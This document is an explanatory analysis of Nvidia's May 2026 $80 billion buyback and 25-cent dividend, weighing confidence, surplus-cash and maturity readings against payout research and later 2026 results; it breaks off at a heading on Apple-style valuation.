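# Nvidia's $80 billion buyback and 25-cent dividend of May 2026

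## What Nvidia announced in May 2026 and how the payouts work

On 20 May 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose processors do much of the world's artificial intelligence computing, announced that its board had authorized it to spend a further $80.0 billion on buying back its own shares and had raised the quarterly dividend from $0.01 to $0.25 a share. The board had approved both measures on 18 May. Nvidia published them with its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, the financial year that runs from 26 January 2026 to late January 2027.

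The $80.0 billion buyback authorization has no expiry date. Nvidia (2026) reported in the same release that $38.5 billion remained from earlier authorizations, bringing the total to $118.5 billion. The company set 26 June as the payment date for the new dividend, which was due to shareholders on the register on 4 June, the record date. A holder of 100 shares was due $25, up from $1 the previous quarter.

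Nvidia was founded in California in 1993 and became known for its graphics chips for personal computers. Its shares have traded publicly since January 1999, when they sold for $12 each, according to Nvidia's investor pages. Graphics chips also proved well suited to training and running AI models, and data centers brought in $75.2 billion of the company's $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026. Nvidia's market value was $5.4 trillion on the day of the announcement, according to KIRO 7's *Nvidia Q1 results surpass Wall Street expectations* (2026).

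The money for the payouts comes mostly from customers building AI data centers, so the payouts have drawn attention as a possible sign of how long that building will continue. They could mean that Nvidia's managers are confident in the company's future cash flow. Less flattering explanations are that the company has run short of profitable uses for its cash, wants a higher valuation for its shares, or is spending shareholders' money badly.

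A dividend pays every shareholder the same amount of cash per share. In a share repurchase, or buyback, a company buys its own shares from shareholders who want to sell, which leaves fewer shares to divide its profit among. Only the sellers receive cash, but the remaining shareholders each own a slightly larger part of the company. A company's payouts are its dividends and buybacks combined. A repurchase authorization is the board's permission to buy back shares up to a stated sum.

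Payouts are usually compared with free cash flow, which Nvidia defines as cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as licensed technology. In the first quarter, operations brought in $50.3 billion and that spending was $1.8 billion, leaving free cash flow of $48.6 billion. The measure does not subtract what Nvidia spends on stakes in other companies.

Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, presented the buyback and the dividend to analysts on the afternoon of 20 May and added that Nvidia planned to return roughly 50% of free cash flow to shareholders this year. Kress misread the new dividend as $0.20. According to FactSet's transcript, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, Jensen Huang, corrected the figure a few minutes later and joked that the extra five cents would matter to large shareholders. Five cents on every Nvidia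 share comes to about $1.2 billion a quarter.

### How Nvidia buys back its shares

Most buybacks take place on the stock exchange. A broker buys the shares for the company at the market price, and the sellers usually don't know that the company is the buyer. Nvidia can also buy shares through private deals with large holders or through structured agreements, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a structured agreement, a company typically pays a bank up front and the bank delivers the shares over time.

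A company that buys its own shares could push up the price, and it may know things about its business that the sellers do not. Two of the Commission's rules deal with these problems. In general, Rule 10b-18 protects a company from a charge of manipulation if it uses one broker a day, stays out of the opening trade and the last minutes of the session, pays no more than the going price, and buys no more than a quarter of the average daily volume. Rule 10b5-1 lets a company set its instructions while it holds no undisclosed information, so that the broker can keep buying later, when the company itself could not.

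The volume limit barely constrains Nvidia because its shares trade so heavily. MarketBeat put the average at about 157 million shares a day around the time of the announcement, and a quarter of that is about 39 million. Buying that many a day at the May price, Nvidia could in principle have spent the whole $80 billion in about two weeks.

Nvidia has bought shares far more slowly, and at an uneven pace. It bought 8.2 million shares in the first four weeks of fiscal 2027 and 9.0 million in the next four. In the five weeks to 26 April it bought 91.1 million, at an average of $184.98. Those five weeks accounted for more than four-fifths of the quarter's total of 108 million shares, which Nvidia bought for $20.2 billion. Management changed the pace under the same board authorization.

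The $80 billion authorization allows Nvidia to buy back up to that much stock but does not oblige it to buy any. The company can suspend the program at any time, and repurchases depend on market conditions, its operating needs and other investment opportunities. Nvidia (2012) included a similar warning with its results, adding that its buyback program at the time did not oblige it to acquire any particular amount of stock. At the end of July 2026, about $99.0 billion of the $118.5 billion was still unspent, as Nvidia (2026) reported with its second-quarter results. In September the board added another $150 billion, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026).

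The dividend is also discretionary, and each payment depends on the directors still judging that it serves the shareholders. In practice, a dividend is harder to withdraw than a buyback is to slow down, because a dividend cut is public on the day the board makes it, while a pause in repurchases appears only in the next quarterly report. Kress told analysts that Nvidia would review the dividend regularly as the business grew. The company kept the payment due on 1 October at $0.25.

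American companies also pay a 1% federal tax on buybacks, but not on dividends, under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The tax applies to the value of the shares a company repurchases minus the value of the shares it issues, including those it gives employees as pay. If Nvidia bought $80 billion of stock and issued none, it would owe $800 million. If it also issued $20 billion of stock to employees in the same period, it would owe 1% of the remaining $60 billion, or $600 million.

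Nvidia said the first-quarter tax was not significant and gave no figure, but its accounts allow an estimate. At the average prices Nvidia paid, the shares it bought cost about $20.03 billion before tax. The recorded cost of the repurchases, which includes the tax, was $20.17 billion. The difference of roughly $140 million is close to 1% of the quarter's purchases net of new shares issued to employees. Nvidia spent less cash on buybacks during the quarter, $19.3 billion, presumably because some trades had yet to settle and the tax is due later.

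### What the measures cost and what they buy

Nvidia had 24.2 billion shares outstanding on 15 May 2026, so a quarterly dividend of $0.25 per share costs about $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. The previous quarter's dividend of $0.01 per share cost $243 million, little more than 1% of what Nvidia returned to shareholders that quarter. Almost all of the money was returned through buybacks.

The new dividend is still small for an individual shareholder. Four payments of $0.25 make $1.00 a year, and the shares closed at $223.47 on 20 May, so the dividend yield (the yearly dividend as a percentage of the share price) was about 0.45%, compared with 0.02% at the old rate. An investor with $10,000 in Nvidia shares could expect about $45 a year instead of less than $2.

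The buyback is larger than the dividend in dollars, but it is also small relative to Nvidia's size. At $223.47 a share, $80 billion buys about 358 million shares, or 1.5% of the company, the same percentage MarketBeat calculated. If Nvidia used the full $118.5 billion at that price, it would retire about 2.2% of its shares.

A buyback raises earnings per share by dividing the same profit among fewer shares. If the number of shares falls by a fraction *f*, earnings per share are multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 0.0148, the gain is about 1.5%. Nvidia earned $1.87 a share in the first quarter, excluding gains on its holdings in other companies and a few smaller items. With 358 million fewer shares, it would have earned $1.90.

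That calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but the share price would. At about $185 a share, the average Nvidia paid in the first quarter, $80 billion would have bought 1.8% of the company. At twice the May price, it would buy about 0.7%. New shares issued to employees also offset part of the buyback. Nvidia bought 108 million shares in the first quarter, but its share count fell by only 83 million.

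The buyback also gives up the interest that the cash would have earned. Nvidia received $540 million of interest in the quarter on roughly $50 billion of cash and debt securities, an annual rate of about 4.3%. At that rate, $80 billion would earn about $3.5 billion a year, or $2.9 billion after tax at 17%, the middle of Nvidia's expected range. That is about 1.6% of annualized first-quarter profit, again excluding investment gains. So if Nvidia would otherwise have left the money in bonds, the lost interest would at first cancel the whole gain in earnings per share. The buyback would raise earnings per share more than holding bonds would only if profit grows, because the 1.5% gain would then apply to a larger profit while the lost interest stayed about the same. Each retired share also saves Nvidia $1 a year in dividends, or about $358 million a year on the full $80 billion.

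An increase of 1.5% is small compared with the growth of the business. On the same measure, earnings per share rose 18% in a single quarter, from $1.59 to $1.87, and had been $0.78 a year earlier. A buyback of this size could not cause a rise that large or hide a serious fall in earnings.

### Nvidia's earlier dividends and authorizations

Nvidia has paid a dividend since late 2012, but share splits make the amounts it declared in different years hard to compare. In a split, a company replaces each share with several, and the price of each falls in proportion. Nvidia split its shares four for one in 2021 and ten for one in June 2024, so one share from before the 2021 split has become 40. The declared dividend per share fell from $0.16 in 2020 to $0.04 in 2021 and $0.01 in 2024, but The Motley Fool's *What is the dividend payout for Nvidia?* (2024) pointed out that the splits hid an increase.

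The first payment was 7.5 cents a share. Nvidia (2013) first raised the dividend a year later, to 8.5 cents, and it had reached 14 cents by the end of 2016 (Nvidia, 2016). The largest increase before 2026 came with the ten-for-one split, when Nvidia (2024) raised the dividend by 150%, from 4 cents to 10, equal to 1 cent per share after the split. Dividing each older amount by the ratios of later splits makes the amounts comparable.

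| Date | Quarterly dividend as declared | In shares of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 7.5 cents | 0.19 cents |
| November 2013 | 8.5 cents | 0.21 cents |
| November 2016 | 14 cents | 0.35 cents |
| 2020 | 16 cents | 0.40 cents |
| 2021, after the four-for-one split | 4 cents | 0.40 cents |
| May 2024, before the ten-for-one split | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| May 2026 | 25 cents | 25 cents |

The dividend grew about fivefold in nearly twelve years, then 25-fold in one step in May 2026. That step was so large in good part because the dividend had been so low. When Nvidia started paying in 2012, 7.5 cents a quarter gave a yield of 2.4% on a share price of $12.61. That price is equivalent to about 32 cents in 2026 shares, so the share price had risen about 700-fold by the time of the announcement, while the dividend had grown only about fivefold. Even at $0.25 a quarter, the yield is less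 than a fifth of what it was in 2012.

Nvidia's buybacks go back further, to August 2004. The company spent $1.46 billion in the program's first eight years, less than it spent in the slowest four weeks of early 2026. Early authorizations were small and had end dates. Nvidia added $1 billion in November 2013, with the total available until January 2016, and $2 billion in November 2016, with the total available until December 2020.

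The recent authorizations are much larger and do not expire. On 26 August 2024, the board approved $50.0 billion, when $7.5 billion remained from earlier approvals (Nvidia, 2024). Exactly a year later, it approved another $60.0 billion, with $14.7 billion remaining (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia paid out $41.1 billion over fiscal 2026, nearly all of it through buybacks, and ended that year with $58.5 billion of its authorization unused (Nvidia, 2026). First-quarter purchases reduced that to $38.5 billion by the time the directors met in May.

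Given this record, the $80 billion looks largely like a renewal. The board had added to the program in each of the two previous summers, both times when about one quarter's worth of purchases remained. In May 2026 it acted three months earlier, with nearly two quarters' worth left. At the first-quarter pace of $20.2 billion, the new authorization would last about a year. The dividend increase was a clearer change from past practice. It raised the annual payout from about $1 billion to $24 billion, and shareholders will expect the higher dividend to continue every quarter.

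## Nvidia's explanation: confidence in long-term cash flow

On the May call, Kress attributed the higher dividend to "confidence in our long-term free cash flow outlook" and to a commitment to share the company's success with shareholders, according to FactSet's transcript. She had just told analysts that research and development and strategic investment came first. Strategic investment here means putting money into suppliers, and into companies that buy or build on Nvidia's chips, to expand the market for those chips. None of the eight analysts who then asked questions mentioned the payouts.

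Nvidia's management attributes its confidence to customers' orders and plans. Kress told the analysts that Nvidia had "full confidence" in $1 trillion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips between 2025 and the end of 2027. She also expected global spending on AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade. That evening, in Key Context's *An Interview with NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress* (2026), she rejected the idea that Nvidia's growth was close to its peak. She said customers had already placed orders beyond the current year, and some were asking for more than they had ordered.

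The dividend has no end date, but the $1 trillion forecast covered about nineteen months from the day of the call. Beyond that, the outlook depended on forecasts and on building plans that customers can change.

### How the promise changed between March and November

Nvidia's managers had already promised in March to return about 50% of free cash flow through buybacks and dividends, according to *NVDA (Analyst Huddle)* (2026), Dolphin Research's notes from an analyst meeting at GTC, the company's developer conference. These payouts ranked third among the uses of cash, after the supply chain and investment in the companies and developers around Nvidia's products. Nvidia intended to meet its existing investment commitments in the first half of the year and then buy back more stock. The 50% did not account for demand beyond the $1 trillion already in view, so management saw room to raise it.

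In May, Kress repeated the figure as "roughly 50%" and applied it to "this year". A few hours later, Key Context asked whether the 50% was the permanent plan after this year, and she answered "Yes". She also agreed that continued growth would mean hundreds of billions of dollars in payouts, and said a total of $1 trillion was "on the horizon".

Kress gave no date for the $1 trillion. Half of free cash flow at the first-quarter rate is about $97 billion a year, so Nvidia would need a little over ten years to pay out $1 trillion, or about five if free cash flow doubled and stayed there.

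At a session in Taipei in early June, Nvidia gave analysts a fuller explanation than the earlier one-word answer to an interviewer. It planned to return 50% or more of free cash flow this year, next year and beyond, and to increase both buybacks and dividends over time, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Taipei Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026). This turned March's approximate one-year target of half of free cash flow into a minimum with no end date.

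Nvidia changed its wording again on the third-quarter results call of 17 November. Management intended to return all excess free cash flow, net of strategic uses, according to the call summary in AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. By then Nvidia had returned 65% of its free cash flow for the year to date, comfortably above the minimum it had set in June.

### Why "excess" is not a fixed share

Returning "all excess free cash flow" may give shareholders more than returning half of free cash flow. Shareholders receive what is left after Nvidia decides how much to spend on strategic uses, so they get more than half only if those uses take less than half.

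Key Context's question described the 50% as coming after supply prepayments and strategic investments, and Kress did not correct that description. The 50% could therefore have a third meaning, half of what remains after those uses, which is a smaller sum than half of free cash flow. The table applies each formula to a year with $100 billion of free cash flow.

| Strategic uses | Half of free cash flow | Half of what remains | All of what remains |
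|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

The formulas also differ in who bears the cost of a large new investment. Under a promise of half, Nvidia would have to fund any investment beyond the other half by borrowing or drawing on its savings. Under the November wording, it could pay shareholders less and still keep its promise. The June minimum would prevent that if it still applies, since shareholders would receive whichever sum was larger, but AlphaSense's summary doesn't include a minimum.

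Management largely decides what counts as a strategic use. On the November call, it named support for suppliers, including possible prepayments to help them expand, as well as selected investments and financing or guarantees for customers. Prepayments normally reduce cash from operations, so they lower free cash flow and would shrink the payout under any of the formulas. Buying stakes in other companies does not reduce free cash flow, so these purchases are the main difference between the columns of the table. Guarantees are harder to classify because they cost nothing unless the customer fails to pay, but a cautious company might hold back cash against them, and that cash would no longer be "excess".

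Nvidia's timetable for buybacks is more specific than the term "excess". AlphaSense reports that management still planned to use the remaining $227 billion of its repurchase authorization by the end of fiscal 2028, in late January 2028. *Nvidia (Q3 Results)*, a note from the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, also describes a plan to return the money over the next five quarters. That is about $45 billion a quarter, roughly double Nvidia's third-quarter buybacks and slightly more than that quarter's free cash flow of $43.8 billion. The plan therefore relies on cash flow continuing to grow, or on money from other sources. The authorization still does not oblige Nvidia to buy anything, but investors can check its progress against a specific amount and date.

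### Why a dividend might reveal what managers expect

Managers know more about their company's prospects than investors do. If they dislike cutting dividends, they should raise them only when they expect to be able to keep paying the higher amount, so investors could learn something about those prospects from a raise. The idea owes much to the economist John Lintner. For *Distribution of Incomes of Corporations Among Dividends, Retained Earnings, and Taxes* (1956), he interviewed executives at 28 established American industrial companies and studied the companies' dividend decisions from 1947 to 1953. The executives started from the existing dividend, asked whether there was a good reason to change it, and avoided increases that they might soon have to reverse.

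Most had a target share of earnings in mind but moved toward it gradually. Lintner described the behavior with an equation:

ΔD = a + c(rE − D₋₁)

Here ΔD is the change in the yearly dividend, E is earnings, r is the target share of earnings, D₋₁ is the previous year's dividend and c is the fraction of the gap between rE and D₋₁ that the company closes in a year. The constant a is usually positive, to reflect that managers are more reluctant to cut dividends than to raise them. For American corporations as a whole between 1918 and 1941, Lintner's estimates imply that the target was about half of earnings and that companies closed about 30% of the gap each year.

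Lintner's numbers, leaving out the constant, would give Nvidia a dividend of about 29 cents a quarter, close to the 25 cents it chose. First-quarter earnings of $1.87 a share come to $7.48 a year, and half of that is $3.74. The old dividend was $0.04 a year, which leaves a gap of $3.70. Closing 30% of the gap would add $1.11 a year. The match is partly luck, and there is no sign that Nvidia's directors follow such a rule, but the 25-fold increase was not bold by Lintner's standard.

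Alon Brav, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Roni Michaely surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed another 23 for *Payout Policy in the 21st Century* (2005). About 94% of those at dividend-paying companies said they tried to avoid reducing the dividend. About 88% expected bad consequences from a cut, while fewer than a quarter of those at companies with buybacks expected any from reducing repurchases. Some interviewees said they would sell assets, borrow heavily or lay off many employees before cutting a dividend. Executives treated maintaining the dividend as about as important as investment, and bought back shares with whatever cash was left after both.

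If Nvidia's managers think like the surveyed executives, the $24 billion a year in dividends is better evidence of their expectations than the larger buyback, because Nvidia can slow the buyback without much embarrassment. Nvidia's November promise to return what remains after strategic uses is very close to how those executives described their own repurchases.

The same survey gives less support to the strict form of the theory. Sudipto Bhattacharya (1979) had argued that a dividend can work as a signal because a weak company that imitated it would run short of cash and have to raise money from outside on poor terms. The executives whom Brav and his co-authors questioned thought that dividends conveyed information to investors, but few said they paid costly dividends to prove their company's strength.

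The dividend is also small by Nvidia's own standards. It costs $24 billion a year, about 12% of free cash flow at the first-quarter rate. Free cash flow could fall by seven-eighths and still cover it. Management could have declared the same 25 cents even if it had privately expected AI spending to halve.

### The evidence from earlier dividend increases

If dividend increases revealed what managers foresaw, earnings should tend to grow unusually fast after them. *Do Changes in Dividends Signal the Future or the Past?* (1997), by Shlomo Benartzi, Roni Michaely and Richard Thaler, tested this using 7,186 yearly observations of 1,025 American companies from 1979 to 1991, including 4,249 with a dividend increase. Earnings had risen strongly in the year of the increase and the year before it, but showed no unexpected growth afterwards. Larger dividend increases did not predict better earnings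 than smaller ones.

Nvidia's announcement looks much like the typical case, on a far larger scale. The board raised the dividend after a year in which quarterly earnings per share more than doubled. The evidence from Benartzi and his co-authors suggests that this past growth adequately explains the 25-fold increase, and that the size of the increase does little to predict how fast earnings will grow next.

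Doron Nissim and Amir Ziv (2001) disputed the finding. They used a different model of the earnings investors should have expected, and found that dividend changes did predict later profits. Gustavo Grullon, Michaely, Benartzi and Thaler (2005) replied that the link disappeared once the model accounted for the tendency of unusually high or low earnings to return toward normal. A forecast of faster growth is therefore the least supported interpretation of a higher dividend.

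The evidence better supports a more modest version of the argument, that managers raise dividends when they believe recent gains will last. Benartzi and his co-authors also found that companies that raised their dividends were less likely than companies that left them unchanged to see their earnings fall afterward. *Signaling Safety* (2021), by Michaely, Stefano Rossi and Michael Weber, found that cash flows became steadier, but not larger, after dividend increases.

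By this reasoning, Nvidia's directors probably expected the business to keep producing well over $24 billion a year through any downturn they thought likely. That is informative because Nvidia's sales have fallen sharply in past chip cycles, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that AI spending will keep rising. The studies also deal mostly with mature companies and ordinary dividend increases. Few of those companies had doubled their earnings in a year, and fewer still had done so by selling to one fast-growing industry.

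### The pledge after Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026. The board appointed Kress interim chief executive and said at the time that it did not intend to reinstate him, as Mint (2026) reported. Five days later, Kress led the call on which Nvidia promised to return all excess free cash flow and kept the dividend at $0.25, payable on 23 December.

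Kress had set out the payout plan in May and described it as permanent, so the plan's main spokesperson stayed on after the chief executive changed. The deadline for completing the buyback also seems to predate the resignation, since AlphaSense describes it as a plan that management was continuing. Kress did change her tone on the uses of cash that take priority over payouts to shareholders. She told analysts that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees", according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*.

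Stricter rules for investments would leave more cash for payouts under the "excess" formula, but Nvidia could direct the savings to suppliers instead. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told the same outlet that Nvidia would probably use its balance sheet for suppliers rather than to finance neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing power. That shift would not necessarily reduce the total cash going to strategic uses.

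The board reversed itself on 23 November and reinstated Huang with immediate effect. Nvidia's announcement did not mention payouts. Kress returned as finance chief and told a UBS conference on 1 December that the company's momentum was intact, though she also called the moment a chance to consider how Nvidia might "operate differently", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. Asked whether AI capital spending could peak in 2027 or 2028, she said she had seen no data to support that view, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. Her outlook had not changed since May, when she cited it to explain the dividend.

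The accounts behind that outlook came into question the same week. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, and the next day it reported a delayed filing, according to headlines listed with finanzen.at's *2 Key Takeaways From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Latest All-Hands Meeting* (2026). A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Every version of the pledge is a share of cash flow, which is calculated from those accounts, though a material weakness does not mean that Nvidia's figures are wrong.

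## The view that Nvidia is running out of profitable uses for its cash

Kress presented the higher dividend as a sign of confidence. But Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* explained on 21 May that when a fast-growing company sharply raises its payout, Wall Street tends to take it as an unspoken admission that good investments are getting scarce. Axios added that the company may also be preparing for slower growth.

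The argument for this view is that a company that can earn 50% a year on a new project should not hand the cash to shareholders who might earn 10% elsewhere. Nvidia's managers, who can see which projects are available, chose to return about half of free cash flow to shareholders. First-quarter sales of data center computing products also fell slightly short of analysts' expectations, at $60.4 billion against $60.8 billion. Axios noted that Nvidia was about to change how it reported such figures, which would make later comparisons harder.

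Either of Axios's two explanations could be true without the other. A company can grow quickly and still have cash to spare if its growth needs little capital. It can also keep spending heavily after its growth ends, as the big oil companies did in the early 1980s.

### Jensen's theory of surplus cash

The oil companies were the main example in the economist Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Jensen defined free cash flow more narrowly than Nvidia does, as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value. The future returns of such a project, discounted at the rate investors require, are worth more than its cost. By his definition, Nvidia's $48.6 billion of free cash flow in the first quarter could be zero if the company had enough of these projects to absorb it.

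Michael Jensen argued that managers with surplus cash tend to keep it and invest it badly. Growth gives them more power and creates senior posts for the people below them, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Keeping the cash also lets them avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising money from outside. He expected the problem to be worst in unusually profitable businesses, where there is too little competition to discourage waste. Nvidia fits that description, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) of about 75%.

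Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, almost the same in nominal dollars as Nvidia's free cash flow in that one quarter of 2026. Oil consumption had fallen and the industry had too much capacity, yet the companies kept exploring. Jensen cited estimates that each dollar they spent yielded discoveries worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Their profits stayed high throughout because their existing assets were earning more, even though returns on new investments were falling.

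Nvidia's current profits are also weak evidence of what it would earn by investing another billion dollars. But Jensen's theory makes a payout good news for shareholders, because managers can't waste cash that has been paid out. He predicted that unexpected payout increases would raise share prices, except at companies that still had profitable projects to fund. Under his theory, shareholders have more reason to worry when a cash-rich company pays out nothing.

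### What happens to companies after they raise dividends

Jensen's theory covers surplus cash. The claim about slower growth comes from the life-cycle theory of dividends, which Bulan and Subramanian, in *The Firm Life Cycle Theory of Dividends*, trace to the economist Dennis Mueller. A young company grows fast by exploiting an innovation. Competitors then copy and improve on it, new markets become harder to find, and eventually the company generates more cash than it can profitably invest. They illustrate the choice with a simple formula for the value of a company:

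V = dE / (k − R(1 − d))

Here E is next year's earnings, d is the fraction paid out, k is the return investors require and R is the return on reinvested money. Suppose E is $10 and k is 10%. A company that pays out everything is worth $100. If it pays out half, it is worth $125 when R is 12% and $83 when R is 8%. A company should therefore keep its earnings while R is above k and pay them out once R falls below k.

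Nvidia's second-quarter profit, excluding investment gains, was 94% of shareholders' equity at an annual rate. With that figure as R, the formula implies that Nvidia should have paid out nothing. But the formula assumes that new investment earns as much as the existing business, and no company could reinvest more than $200 billion a year at 94%. Whether to pay out cash should depend on the return on the next dollar invested, which outsiders can't observe.

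People who hold this view can point to what happened at other companies. *Are Dividend Changes a Sign of Firm Maturity?* (Grullon, Michaely and Swaminathan, 2002) studied companies on the New York and American stock exchanges that raised or cut their dividends between 1967 and 1993. In the years after an increase, companies' return on assets fell and they did not raise their capital expenditure. Their systematic risk, the part of a share's risk that comes from movements in the whole market, also fell. At companies that cut their dividends, both risk and profitability rose.

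Grullon and colleagues interpreted a dividend increase as a sign that a company was passing from fast growth to maturity. This also explains why share prices tend to rise on the news, since investors accept a lower return from a safer company and so pay more for the same earnings. The price reaction was stronger at companies whose risk later fell further. Return on assets falls when assets grow faster than profit, so it can fall even while profit and revenue are rising.

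The sample fits Nvidia poorly because it excluded first dividends and companies on Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade. Nvidia's earlier dividend was so small that the May increase was close to a first dividend. *On the Timing of Dividend Initiations* (Bulan, Subramanian and Tanlu, 2003) followed 2,333 companies from their stock market listings, and 368 of them began paying dividends. These companies were larger and more profitable than non-payers of the same age, held more cash and had fewer growth opportunities. Their profitability and systematic risk did not change significantly in the six years around the first payment, because they had already matured.

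Microsoft, for example, did not announce a dividend until January 2003, although its sales had grown more slowly than its industry's since 1993, according to Bulan and Subramanian. On this evidence, a new dividend tends to come years after a slowdown, so investors who wait for one as a warning will usually be late. When Nvidia raised its payout, its growth was speeding up, from 73% in the previous quarter to 85% in the quarter it reported that day.

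The size of the payment also affects how much investors can learn from it. In *The Information Content of Dividends*, Michaely, Rossi and Weber (2017) argue that a company gives up investments to pay a dividend. They found that cash-flow volatility later fell more per dollar of dividend at companies with smaller earnings, where the sacrifice was greater. Nvidia's dividend is so small relative to its earnings that it probably ruled out few investments, if any.

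### Nvidia's growth since May

If Nvidia's directors expected a slowdown when they approved the payouts, it had not arrived by the autumn. Revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, as the company reported in August (Nvidia, 2026) and November.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $81.6 billion | 85% | 74.9% |
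| Second | $96.2 billion | 106% | 75.0% |
| Third | $115.8 billion | 103% | 74.8% |
| Fourth (forecast) | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% | 91% | 71–72% |

Nvidia also raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, citing stronger demand and additional supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Kress repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue is $130 billion, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, up 96%, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion. The growth rate would fall, but Nvidia would add about $318 billion of revenue, compared with $208 billion the year before.

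The fourth-quarter forecast of $130 billion is weaker than it looks because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would be only about 4% higher than in the third quarter, after quarterly gains of 18% and 20%. However, Nvidia's forecasts have been cautious. In August it predicted $108 billion for the third quarter, and actual revenue was 7% higher.

Two strong quarters are enough to reject the idea that in May Nvidia was about to slow down. They are too short a period to show whether it is maturing in the sense Grullon and colleagues meant, since they measured changes over several years. The forecast for fiscal 2028 can't settle this either, because it comes from the managers whose confidence is in question.

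### The fall in gross margin

Nvidia's profitability is better evidence that the company is maturing than its revenue is. At the midpoint of Nvidia's forecasts, gross margin would fall by more than three points in the fourth quarter, and operating expenses would rise from $9.2 billion to about $11 billion. Operating profit would rise from $77.5 billion in the third quarter to about $82 billion, but because the fourth quarter is a week longer, operating profit per week would fall by about 2%.

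Nvidia attributes the lower margin to rising component and manufacturing costs. It is absorbing those costs on orders it has already accepted, and plans new prices for fiscal 2028. Kress called the fourth quarter the low point and expects a margin of 72–73% next year, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. That would be about two points below the third-quarter margin, a difference worth about $17 billion a year on $741 billion of revenue.

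Nvidia's revenue has grown quickly before while its margin fell. In fiscal 2026, revenue rose 65% while gross margin, excluding some minor items, fell from 75.5% to 71.3%, partly because of a $4.5 billion charge on chips designed for China. Strong demand also commonly raises component costs. Competition would be a more worrying cause of lower margins in Mueller's account of how companies mature. Some of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own AI chips, and on the November call an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from them. Tom's Hardware reported that Kress did not answer directly.

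Return on assets, the measure Grullon and colleagues used, has already fallen. Between the last quarter of fiscal 2026 and the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's earnings per share, excluding investment gains, rose 40%, while its total assets grew 55%. About half of the added assets were stakes in other companies, so the decline comes more from how Nvidia invests its spare cash than from any weakness in chip sales.

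### Why a chip designer has cash to spare

Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of fiscal 2027, 62% more than a year earlier. A company that had run out of ideas would probably not expand its research that quickly. But revenue grew faster, so research spending fell from 9.1% of revenue to 7.5%. Payouts to shareholders rose 87% over the same period, to $45.3 billion, more than three times what Nvidia spent on research.

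Nvidia's free cash flow is what remained after it had paid for that research, because accountants treat research as an operating expense. If Nvidia had doubled its research spending in those six months, it would still have had more than $56 billion of free cash flow, enough to cover the payouts. It probably couldn't have doubled the work as easily as the budget, since experienced chip engineers are scarce and a new chip takes years to design.

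Nvidia spent even less on property, equipment and intangible assets, at $4.4 billion in the same six months, or 2.5% of revenue. It designs chips and pays other companies to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces its processors, while SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply memory. Those companies build and own the factories, and Nvidia pays its share of the cost through the price of each component. When Nvidia's sales double, its suppliers therefore make much of the new capital expenditure.

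Low capital expenditure is thus a poor sign that Nvidia lacks opportunities, because it was low when the company was growing fastest and would also be low in a slump. It does mean that rapid growth produces more cash than Nvidia's own laboratories and offices can use, so the claim about surplus cash is correct in a limited sense. Many large companies are in a similar position. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) describes public stock markets in which companies that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate in both value and earnings.

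The claim goes too far if it means that Nvidia has no profitable use for the money. Demand for its products still exceeded supply in November, according to AlphaSense, so helping suppliers expand could increase sales. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, which it would have had little reason to do if it had no use for its own cash.

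### Evidence that would support the maturity reading

The claim about growth would gain support if revenue in fiscal 2028 fell well short of $741 billion because customers ordered less. A shortfall caused by scarce memory or new export controls would not count, since Nvidia would still have buyers for everything it could make. Nvidia would also look much more like Mueller's mature company if its margins failed to recover after it raised prices, or if it cut prices to compete with its customers' own chips.

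If Nvidia had surplus cash, by contrast, its revenue could keep growing, but payouts would take a rising share of cash flow and spending on research and suppliers would level off even though supply was still short. Heavy losses on Nvidia's stakes in other companies would also be evidence of surplus cash. As with the oil companies' acquisitions, such losses would suggest that Nvidia had run short of good investments before May 2026 and should have paid out more cash sooner.

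## The view that larger payouts would raise Nvidia's valuation, as at Apple

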